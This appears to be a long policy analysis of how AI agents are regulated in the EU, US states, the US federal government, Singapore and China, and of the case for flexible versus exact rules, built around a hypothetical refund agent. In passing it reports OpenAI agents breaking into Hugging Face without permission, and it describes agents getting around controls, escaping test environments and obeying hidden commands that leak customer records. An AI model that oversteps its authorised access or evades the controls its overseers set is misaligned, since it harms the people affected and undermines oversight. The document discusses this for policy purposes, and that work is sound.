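A government that wants to require a particular technique can also accept approved equivalents, as the FAA did with the parachute. The rule would name reasoning monitoring as the default and let a developer use anything it could show to be at least as good. The EU's technical standards for AI are meant to offer a similar choice. This approach gives small firms a clear instruction and still lets inventors use new methods. Proving that a method is as good is difficult, because someone has to measure both methods on the same cases. If approval takes a year, the model may have changed by then. The regulator should publish each approval so that other firms can use the new method without repeating the application.

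An expiry date forces the government to reconsider a rule even if nobody has proposed an alternative. Two years might be reasonable for a rule about reasoning monitoring, given how much the evidence changed between March and December 2026. But if the rule lapsed because officials were busy, firms could drop the technique without replacing it. Short-lived rules can also discourage invention. The scrubber patents suggest that inventors respond to the market they expect, and few would spend three years on a better monitor if the duty to use one might end in two. It would be safer to require the regulator to publish a review by a set date, and to keep the rule in force until then.

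A sandbox lets a firm try something new under supervision, with temporary relief from certain rules. Britain's FCA opened one for financial firms in 2016. A 2020 paper from the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after joining, but that measures interest in their products, not improvements in safety. Ashford and colleagues discuss a similar but older tool, the "innovation waiver" in American environmental law, which allowed a firm to miss a requirement while it developed a better way to meet it. They point out that firms are more willing to try if the regulator is lenient when an honest attempt falls short.

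The retailer could use a sandbox to test whether an automated check can replace human approval. The regulator might suspend the $500 rule for half of the large refunds, chosen at random, and cap the total loss at $5,000. It could then add 200 false requests to each half. If employees caught 180 and the automated check caught 196, the retailer would have good evidence for getting the check approved as an equivalent. A sandbox is much less suitable for an agent that can break into computers, because one failure could harm people who never agreed to the trial.

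Regulators could also require developers to publish their safety methods, including the ones that failed. Google's account of its training accident lets other companies avoid the same mistake, but Google could have kept it private. A duty to publish would spread good techniques sooner, though it might reduce the reward for inventing them if competitors could copy them for free. Patents are one compromise, since an inventor must reveal how an invention works in return for a temporary right to control its use. Goodrich shared its method and still earned money from it.

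Some details should stay confidential. Attackers could use an exact description of a filter to get past it, so developers might share that description only with the regulator and other developers. Publishing a summary of what the technique does, how the developer tested it and how often it failed would carry much less risk.

Governments can also support innovation directly. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant in Kentucky, where engineers worked on the design now used around the world. From 1973 it also paid for a regular conference where power companies, suppliers and researchers compared results. Taylor and colleagues found that research money alone had little effect on patents, but the test site let companies improve a technique that regulation had already given them a reason to buy. A public laboratory where developers could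 test monitors on one another's models might do the same for AI, if the law gave developers a reason to use better monitors.

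## What current AI laws and guidance demand of agents

Most rules that apply to agents today come from laws about AI in general. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models in 2025. In September 2026, leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. Singapore and China have written guidance specifically about agents, while British regulators mostly apply existing laws. The table sorts the main provisions by kind of rule.

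| Provision | Kind of rule | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: do not use AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring | Prescriptive, often broadly worded | Eight bans in force since February 2025; a ninth takes effect in December 2026 |
| EU AI Act: tell people they are dealing with an AI | Prescriptive | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act: manage the risks of high-risk systems | Management-based | Starts December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
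| EU AI Act: let people oversee high-risk systems | Prescriptive, broadly worded | Same dates |
| EU AI Act: make high-risk systems accurate and secure | Performance standard without a number | Same dates |
| EU AI Act: assess and reduce risks from the most capable models | Management-based | In force since August 2025; EU enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | Management-based | In force since January 1, 2026 |
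| New York's RAISE Act: the same, with faster incident reports | Management-based, plus a prescriptive deadline | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| White House accord: set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Prescriptive, but voluntary | Due December 31, 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Mostly management-based, voluntary | Version 1.5, last updated in June 2026 |
| China's guidelines on agents | Management-based for most uses, with testing and registration in sensitive sectors | Issued May 8, 2026; regulators must still fill in the details |

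Most of the more important duties are management-based, and none of these provisions sets a measurable limit on harm. The AI Act comes closest by requiring an "appropriate level" of accuracy and security, but the company that builds a high-risk system chooses the accuracy metric and declares its own figure.

The EU has recently loosened some of its wording. The AI Act used to require companies to aim for a sufficient level of AI knowledge among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires only that companies take measures to support such learning, without having to guarantee any particular level. It also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems with a voluntary one.

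### How the AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act does not mention agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. A company's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a short guide to the law, lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging who can get a loan among the high-risk uses. The retailer's agent is not high-risk when it pays refunds and orders stock, but it would become high-risk if it ranked applicants for holiday jobs.

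The bans apply regardless of risk level, but they rarely concern an agent's ordinary work. The ban on manipulation, for instance, covers deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An agent that talked customers out of $40 refunds would be more likely to break consumer law than this ban.

The newest ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, is a more useful model for agents. A company breaks it by releasing a system intended to produce such material, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council suggest several safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and filtering outputs, but don't require any particular one. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the requirement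 becomes stricter as techniques improve. A similar rule could hold a developer responsible if it had not adopted current defenses and its agent foreseeably obeyed hidden commands.

The AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse, and adopt controls. The company must also test the system against thresholds it has set in advance, and keep the risk analysis up to date for as long as the system is in use.

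The builder must also make human oversight possible. The person in charge has to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and be able to override or stop it. The Act specifies how many people must be involved only for remote identification, such as by face, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions overnight, oversight might mean approving each decision, checking a sample, or having someone awake who can switch it off. The Act leaves such choices largely to technical standards.

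### Who is responsible for an agent in Europe

Under the AI Act, the company that builds a system is its "provider", and the provider of the underlying model has separate duties. The AI company is clearly the model's provider. The retailer built the agent on that model and uses it under its own name, so it is probably both the agent's provider and its deployer. If it had bought a finished agent from a platform, the platform would normally be the provider.

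Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another firm's system for a high-risk use. Suppose a store manager asks a general-purpose office agent to rank 200 job applicants. Once the high-risk duties take effect, that request might make the retailer responsible for a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment of the agent.

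The original supplier must normally provide the information needed for this work, but it need not hand over its documentation if its terms of service clearly rule out high-risk uses. The retailer would then have duties it could not fulfill. To comply with the law, it would have to avoid using the agent for hiring, but a manager who can type any request into the agent may not know that. The AI Act's rules are built around a product's intended purpose, which a general-purpose agent hardly has.

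A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The amending regulation does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. If it does, a company with an old hiring agent has a reason to keep the old model, even if a new one resists hidden commands better. If it doesn't, the agent could change completely and stay exempt.

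Supervision is divided too. The EU's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models and most agents that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise other deployers and most agents built on somebody else's model. If the retailer's agent failed an official test and the retailer blamed the model, as Supreme Beef blamed its suppliers, the national authority would need the AI Office's help.

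### Duties on the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendments did not suspend them.

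A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a framework defining the levels of risk it will accept. For each new model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. The report must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The report resembles a British safety case, except that the developer does not have to wait for an official to accept it.

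The code also sets exact deadlines for the first report of an incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

The EU's detailed code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories may use the code to show how they comply, but the European Parliament and Council describe its legal effect as limited because following it does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. A company that hasn't signed must find another adequate way to comply.

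Loss of control and cyberattacks are largely risks from agents, so the code covers the most dangerous agents through the models they run on. The retailer's decision to let its agent read every customer's record falls outside the code.

### The wait for technical standards

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems are broad, and European standards bodies were to supply the detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, more than a year before the duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the standards were not ready in time. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation was published on July 24, 2026, nine days before the August deadline.

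About four and a half years will have passed between the request for standards and the new starting date of December 2027. A developer that released a model every four months would release about 14 in that time.

The European Parliament and Council also blame the delay on national governments, which were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. Governments have until August 2027, a year longer than originally planned, to open their AI sandboxes (FPF, 2026). Some critics blame the duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time.

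The EU wrote its code of practice much faster. Although nearly a thousand people took part, drafting began in the fall of 2024 and finished the following July, about two months late. The code covers one type of product and a handful of companies, whereas the standards must work for exam scoring, hiring, border control and much else. Details seem to take longest to write when they must fit very different firms, and Coglianese and Lazer would expect a uniform rule to fit such firms badly anyway.

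The delay also counts against the idea that broad wording lets a government act quickly. The EU had its broad duties in law by August 2024 but postponed them because companies and inspectors did not yet have an agreed way to apply them.

### Why computing-power thresholds age

The EU, California and New York all use computing power to decide which developers owe the strictest duties. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

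6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is just above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

A threshold of this kind has the strengths and weaknesses of a prescriptive rule, although it does not require any particular safeguard. It is exact, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do.

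The relationship between computing power and ability keeps changing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ calculations in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would take about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold. The estimate has a wide margin of error and comes from older models, but even at half that pace the figure would fall to about 3 × 10²⁴.

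Developers have also been using more computation to train models, so the threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models while still missing some capable ones. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. A small model can also learn from a large one's answers, and any model may do better with more time to reason. Tools add abilities without any training, as when the retailer connected a card and its agent became able to spend money.

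Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission can change the computing-power threshold, or add a model below it based on factors such as the model's autonomy and access to tools. California's technology department must recommend any updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Computing power is still a convenient way to choose which models regulators should examine first, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the threshold is safe.

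### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 places the most requirements on developers that cross the computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also review it every year and publish their reasons for any significant change.

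A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it covers agents. Developers must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement matters because a company may use its most capable agents internally long before it sells them.

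SB 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks, so it avoids the weakness of the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which requires companies to make plans but not to carry them out. However, a developer can still comply by doing little if its framework doesn't commit it to more. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements.

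California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The deadlines in both laws are much easier to enforce than the substantive requirements.

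The federal government has relied on agreements such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading companies signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

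The companies may therefore have auditors a month before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law.

The government has more control over releases than these commitments suggest. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, while explicitly ruling out a licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)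 treats the result as licensing in practice.

This arrangement doesn't fit any of the four kinds of rule, because the government has not published a requirement for developers to follow. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. The arrangement lets officials respond quickly to a dangerous model, but developers can't know in advance what will satisfy them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

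### Guidance written for agents

The US standards institute, NIST, has no power to regulate AI companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary management system that predates most agents. In early 2026 NIST asked for evidence on how to secure agents and started an initiative to develop standards for them. It also proposed a project on how an agent should prove its identity and what it has permission to do. Such work could eventually give a court or an auditor a definition of reasonable care.

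Singapore has gone further, with a framework written for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government press release, announced the first version in January. The revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, followed four months later and drew on comments from more than 60 companies. Singapore could move faster than the EU partly because compliance is voluntary. Companies are still legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

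The framework begins with a risk assessment that covers, among other things, how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. It then gives fairly specific advice. A company that doesn't want its agent to use a tool should remove the agent's access, not just tell the agent not to use it. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and should generally have no more authority than the person it works for.

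IMDA also recommends human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. But the framework accepts that constant oversight is impractical on a large scale, and says a person could approve only payments above a set amount rather than every one. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take, which would reveal an employee who approves refunds too quickly to check them.

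One of its case studies shows how a company can divide work between an agent and its staff. Dayos, a software firm, replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it proposes a solution and an engineer decides. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos supplied the example and reports how much money it saved but not how many mistakes the agent made, so the case is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

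China's cyberspace, planning and industry authorities issued guidelines on agents in May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. They do not specify which category covers making a payment or deleting a file. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and other lower-risk uses, they will rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules.

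In June, China published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them what *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) calls digital ID cards. In September, TC260, a national standards committee, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, with an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick (央视新闻, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies may therefore treat it as binding, much as British financial firms treated the FSA's speeches.

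Twenty Chinese organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, added their own pact in November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments. Although the pact is presented as self-discipline, its commitments include faster deployment of agents in industry as well as stronger security and user protection.

China has been more exact when targeting a particular harm. Its July rules on AI companions, which aim to prevent emotional dependency, require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They exclude customer service and work assistants, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), so they would not cover a refund agent.

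### What the retailer and its supplier must do

Suppose the retailer sells in Europe and the United States and rents its model from one of the largest American developers. Since August, it has had to make sure European customers know they are writing to an AI, unless this is obvious. A line at the top of each email would probably be enough. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties. The retailer must also take some steps to help its staff understand the agent.

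The AI Act requires little else of the retailer, which does not have to analyze the agent's hazards, keep its error rate below a limit or have a person approve large refunds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply because the retailer has not trained a powerful model. Consumer and data protection laws still apply, and the retailer could use Singapore's framework as a free checklist.

If the retailer starts using the agent to rank job applicants, from December 2027 it will also need a risk management system and a trained person to oversee the agent. It will have to keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI.

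The model's supplier already has a longer list of duties. In Europe it must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and tell the retailer about the model's abilities and limits. In California it must publish its safety framework and follow it, and from January it will have similar duties in New York. If the supplier is one of the six companies in the White House agreement, it has until the end of December to hire an auditor.

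None of these measures clearly requires the supplier to warn the retailer before replacing the model, so the retailer has to ask for that warning in its contract.

Suppose a hidden command makes the agent send 30,000 European customers' records to a stranger. The retailer must normally notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the leak. The supplier would not have to report it in California, because nobody has died and the damage is far below $1 billion. In Europe the leak might count as a serious incident, because the AI Act's definition includes breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as privacy. But the Act requires deployers to tell providers about serious incidents only when the system is high-risk, which a refund agent is not. The supplier, the only company able to make the model more resistant to such commands, might therefore never learn that the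 attack worked, and so never report it.

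## The argument that fast change calls for flexible rules

The European Union asked for technical standards on high-risk AI in 2023, and the duties they support will not begin until December 2027. Delays like this are the main reason many people want flexible rules for AI agents. Their argument has five premises:

1. Agents change faster than governments can rewrite detailed rules.
2. Outdated detail protects people poorly.
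3. Firms know more than regulators about how to make agents safe.
4. The law can make firms use that knowledge for the public's benefit.
5. Regulators can tell a good safety plan from a bad one.

If all five are true, a government should require firms to manage their risks well and leave most of the methods to them, through management-based rules or broad principles. The case for leaving the methods to firms depends on what firms know, what they want and how well regulators can check them. Fast change and outdated detail would not be enough on their own, because a government could also respond by amending its rules more quickly or by banning the most dangerous agents.

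### How fast agents are changing

The most detailed evidence on the pace of change comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which tracked the company's models on an index combining many ability tests. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and found no obvious bottleneck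 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Google reported in October that AI had automated some parts of its research process but had not significantly sped up the whole. At the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to upgrade themselves had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18. Google's report and Kavukcuoglu's statement could both be true if AI helped with data and debugging but people still set the overall pace. A company may also describe its progress more cautiously in a safety report than to a newspaper, where it may want to impress readers.

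Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined results from more than one company. It fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

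The disagreement about acceleration matters to rule-makers mainly when rules can be written quickly. Suppose a detailed rule on testing would have gone out of date after 18 months at the old pace. If its useful life shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, it would last about 16 months at METR's lowest figure, 13 months at 1.4 times the old pace, 9 months at 1.9 times and 6 months at the highest figure. Standards that take more than four years to write would arrive too late even if progress had not sped up at all. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models took about ten months, so acceleration does make a difference there.

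### What stays the same when the model changes

A rule goes out of date only if the things it describes change. A new model does not change how much a mistaken refund costs the retailer, so exact rules about the retailer's own systems should last longer than rules about how a model works or how attackers write their emails.

| Control | Exact rule that could last for years | What may need updating |
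|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The payment software, not the agent, enforces a daily cap. | The definition of a payment, if the agent starts giving store credit |
| Access rights | Each agent has its own account and can reach only the systems on a written list. | The list, whenever the agent gets a new tool |
| Logs | The retailer records every payment, message and file change where the agent cannot edit the record. | Any duty to keep the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative |
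| Power to stop | The employee on duty can cut off all the agent's tools within one minute. | The method, if the agent hands work to other agents |

American brokers have faced similar limits on orders for more than a decade, although trading software has changed a great deal. AI agents could strain such limits more, because a more capable agent may be better at getting around controls. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission. A written list of permitted systems would still be a sensible rule after such a break-in, but the software enforcing it would need to be stronger. A government could pair the exact rule with a broader duty to keep its enforcement effective.

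Outdated details do the most damage in rules about a particular technique, such as a required list of suspicious phrases. But a two-year-old spending cap would still limit losses.

Supporters of flexible rules accept some exact ones. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulation might require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves. They also think AI-assisted car brakes should pass the same tests as any other brakes. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of workshops on regulating the most advanced models in 2023, considered protecting models from theft the area closest to ready for regulation, since existing software security standards already covered much of it.

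### What firms know, and what they gain by using it

Developers have advantages over regulators. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models, and pay much higher salaries than other research institutions.

A company can know more than the regulator about its AI systems and still not know enough. METR writes that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

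A firm can also overlook a fairly ordinary risk. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark street in Arizona. According to Coglianese and Crum, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her or predict whether their paths would cross. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is a plausible benefit of making a firm explain its plan to someone else, although the need for more night testing is easier to see after the crash.

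Making firms act on what they know is harder. Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push developers to spend too little on safety, especially if developers believe the winner will take most of the market. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September. But METR found that in October his company was still moving at about twice its earlier pace. A company may be unwilling to slow down alone even if its managers think everyone should.

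Promises have not solved this problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments it would publish with such models. Google published a short report later that month. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter federal law, accuses each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments during the past two years. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary.

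A law can change these incentives if breaking it costs enough. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $200 million in sales. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than four hours of those sales, so the fine alone would give the developer little reason to wait. A regulator that could hold back the model for a month until the developer corrected its plan would impose a cost 200 times as large. The law can probably make developers use their knowledge for the public's benefit, but few current laws give regulators that kind of power.

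### Whether regulators can recognize a good plan

Schuett and colleagues argue that a regulator can judge a safety practice much more easily than it can write a detailed rule for one. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report supports this, because METR could identify weaknesses without first writing a rule on how to conduct surveys. It criticized the staff survey's framing and coarse questions, citing earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic's argument overlooked a way AI might greatly speed up research.

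However, METR could judge the survey because Anthropic had described it. A skilled official who read only the public version of the August report would have missed the doubts METR found in the private version.

Some governments are building the necessary skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released from 2022 to October 2025. Regulators can also borrow expertise from organizations such as METR, which works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But METR relies on developers for access to their models, so any limits developers set might also constrain a regulator that depended on METR.

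METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the staff a regulator would need. Examining one question at one company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If a regulator reviewed five developers twice a year on each of the four dangers in the EU's code of practice, and each review took as much work, the 40 reviews would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people working 46 weeks a year.

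A government could afford 24 specialists, although it might struggle to recruit them. Reviewing 10,000 deployers once a year, at only one person-week each, would take about 217 people, who would need to understand subjects as different as refunds and hospital schedules. The premise that regulators can recognize a good plan is therefore reasonable for a few developers, if the regulator can see their evidence, but much weaker for ordinary deployers.

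### Management-based rules as a leash

Coglianese and Crum compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore while a person holds the other end. They contrast the leash with a guardrail, which stays in one place and works without anyone's attention. Under management-based regulation, regulators could inspect a firm's risk management plan and information about how the firm trained its system.

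The length and strength of the leash would depend on the danger. Coglianese and Crum suggest first asking, "What's the worst that can happen because of the AI?" For a movie recommender, the answer might be that customers cancel their subscriptions. If a training method had already caused leaks of sensitive information, the regulator might monitor firms using it more often or require them to get their plans approved. Coglianese and Crum cite the studies of pollution planning and juice safety as evidence that such rules can work, but the results of both studies could have other explanations.

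This proposal fits the variety of agents well, but it is less helpful to a small retailer that wants to know what practical steps to take. This is one reason to keep some exact rules alongside it.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose regulating developers of the most advanced models with broad principles at first, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent evaluators would closely monitor compliance. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some officials might work permanently in its offices. Governments would urgently hire and train staff. The rules would become more specific as good practices emerged.

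Supporters of flexible rules would still make some requirements specific. Lawmakers can already specify what information developers must report about their models. They would keep requirements for preventing misuse broad for longer, because the best techniques keep changing. For several years developers relied heavily on human ratings to train models to refuse harmful requests, but research in 2024 suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behavior might work better.

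The proposal rests on seven assumptions, which have held up unevenly.

| Assumption in 2024 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from the most advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly. | Still true. Incidents have made some risks from agents clearer, but abilities continue to change quickly. |
| Many safety practices are new. | Partly true. Spending limits and access controls are well established, while tests for rare harms and monitoring of a model's reasoning are not. |
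| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. | Mostly true for work inside the model. Other firms can improve payment controls, and outside researchers can devise attacks. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public's. | Well supported, although OpenAI has held back at least one model at its own expense. |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information. | Still true in most places, but less so in Britain, where AISI tests models itself. |
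| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules. | Plausible. The best recent evidence comes from METR, which is not a regulator. |
| Developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires. | True of the largest. It does not extend to small deployers. |

Schuett and colleagues accept that more exact rules might be better when good safety measures exist and lawmakers can describe them, when people outside the leading AI developers can improve those measures about as well as the developers can, and when legal certainty is an important goal. The retailer's spending limit meets all three conditions. Payment companies know how to enforce a cap and can improve the software, and a small firm benefits from knowing exactly what the law requires. So the same reasoning that supports principles for developers also supports some exact rules for deployers.

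American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules and later moving toward principles. The government could start with rules because it had its own experts to write them, and few governments have enough in-house expertise to do the same for advanced AI.

### Supervisors with wide discretion

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a government should give officials both the power to demand information and broad freedom to decide what to do with it only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills concludes that supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets these conditions.

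The retailer would fail it, because consumer law and a few exact limits can deal with bad refunds. For developers, the hardest condition to meet is that supervision must be able to work. British supervisors had wide discretion over Northern Rock and made little use of it. Discretion can also make inconsistency hard to detect, which is a risk with the American government's unpublished arrangements for testing models before release. Publishing the reasons for major decisions, with trade secrets removed, would reduce that risk and still leave officials flexibility.

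### Clear conditions for stopping deployment

ARI objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It wants mandatory standards set by the government, tests before and after release, and independent checks that developers comply. Because hardly any private firms can do these checks yet, ARI would have the government do them at first. It also wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting, pausing or prohibiting a model.

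The procedure would be clear, but one of its triggers is vague. ARI would allow a halt when a model poses "substantial risks to public safety", which is about as broad as the "acceptable level" of risk that Schuett and colleagues propose. Exact triggers might include a developer not submitting its test results, or a model breaking out of its test environment during an official evaluation. These would be easy to apply but would miss dangers nobody had listed, so a law would probably also need a broad power to stop deployment.

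ARI and the supporters of flexible rules differ most over what happens when the regulator is unsure. Under ARI's proposal, a model has to pass an evaluation before public release, so the regulator's doubts can delay it. An ordinary management-based rule lets the developer release the model once it has done the required analysis, even if the regulator still has doubts. A government could write a broad duty and still put the burden of proof on the developer, as Britain does by making an offshore operator wait until officials accept its safety case.

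### When flexibility becomes self-regulation

The most serious objection to flexible rules is that regulators may be unable to judge what firms submit. A developer would then choose its own goals, design its own tests and decide whether it had passed. It would be regulating itself, even if the law required a lot of documents. California's SB 53 comes close to this, since developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. The objection also applies to small deployers, whose plans an inspector might never read.

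Coglianese and Crum recognize that firms may "go through the motions" and call for audits by regulators or other outsiders. This is a sensible condition, but it doesn't help a government that lacks capable auditors. In Gujarat, audits were badly misleading until a different party chose and paid the auditors.

Exact rules also fail without enforcement, as New York City found with its law on hiring software, but they usually take less skill to enforce. A junior inspector can check whether a spending cap works by trying to exceed it. Judging whether a developer has done enough to stop its model from breaking into other computers may take a team of specialists with confidential access. Poor oversight therefore does more harm to flexible rules.

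Toner and Fist offer a more practical response to the shortage of expertise. They would start by requiring developers to register advanced models and report their abilities, test results and safety practices. Officials would learn from handling this information and could write better requirements later. The weakness is that developers might release several more generations of models while the regulator is learning.

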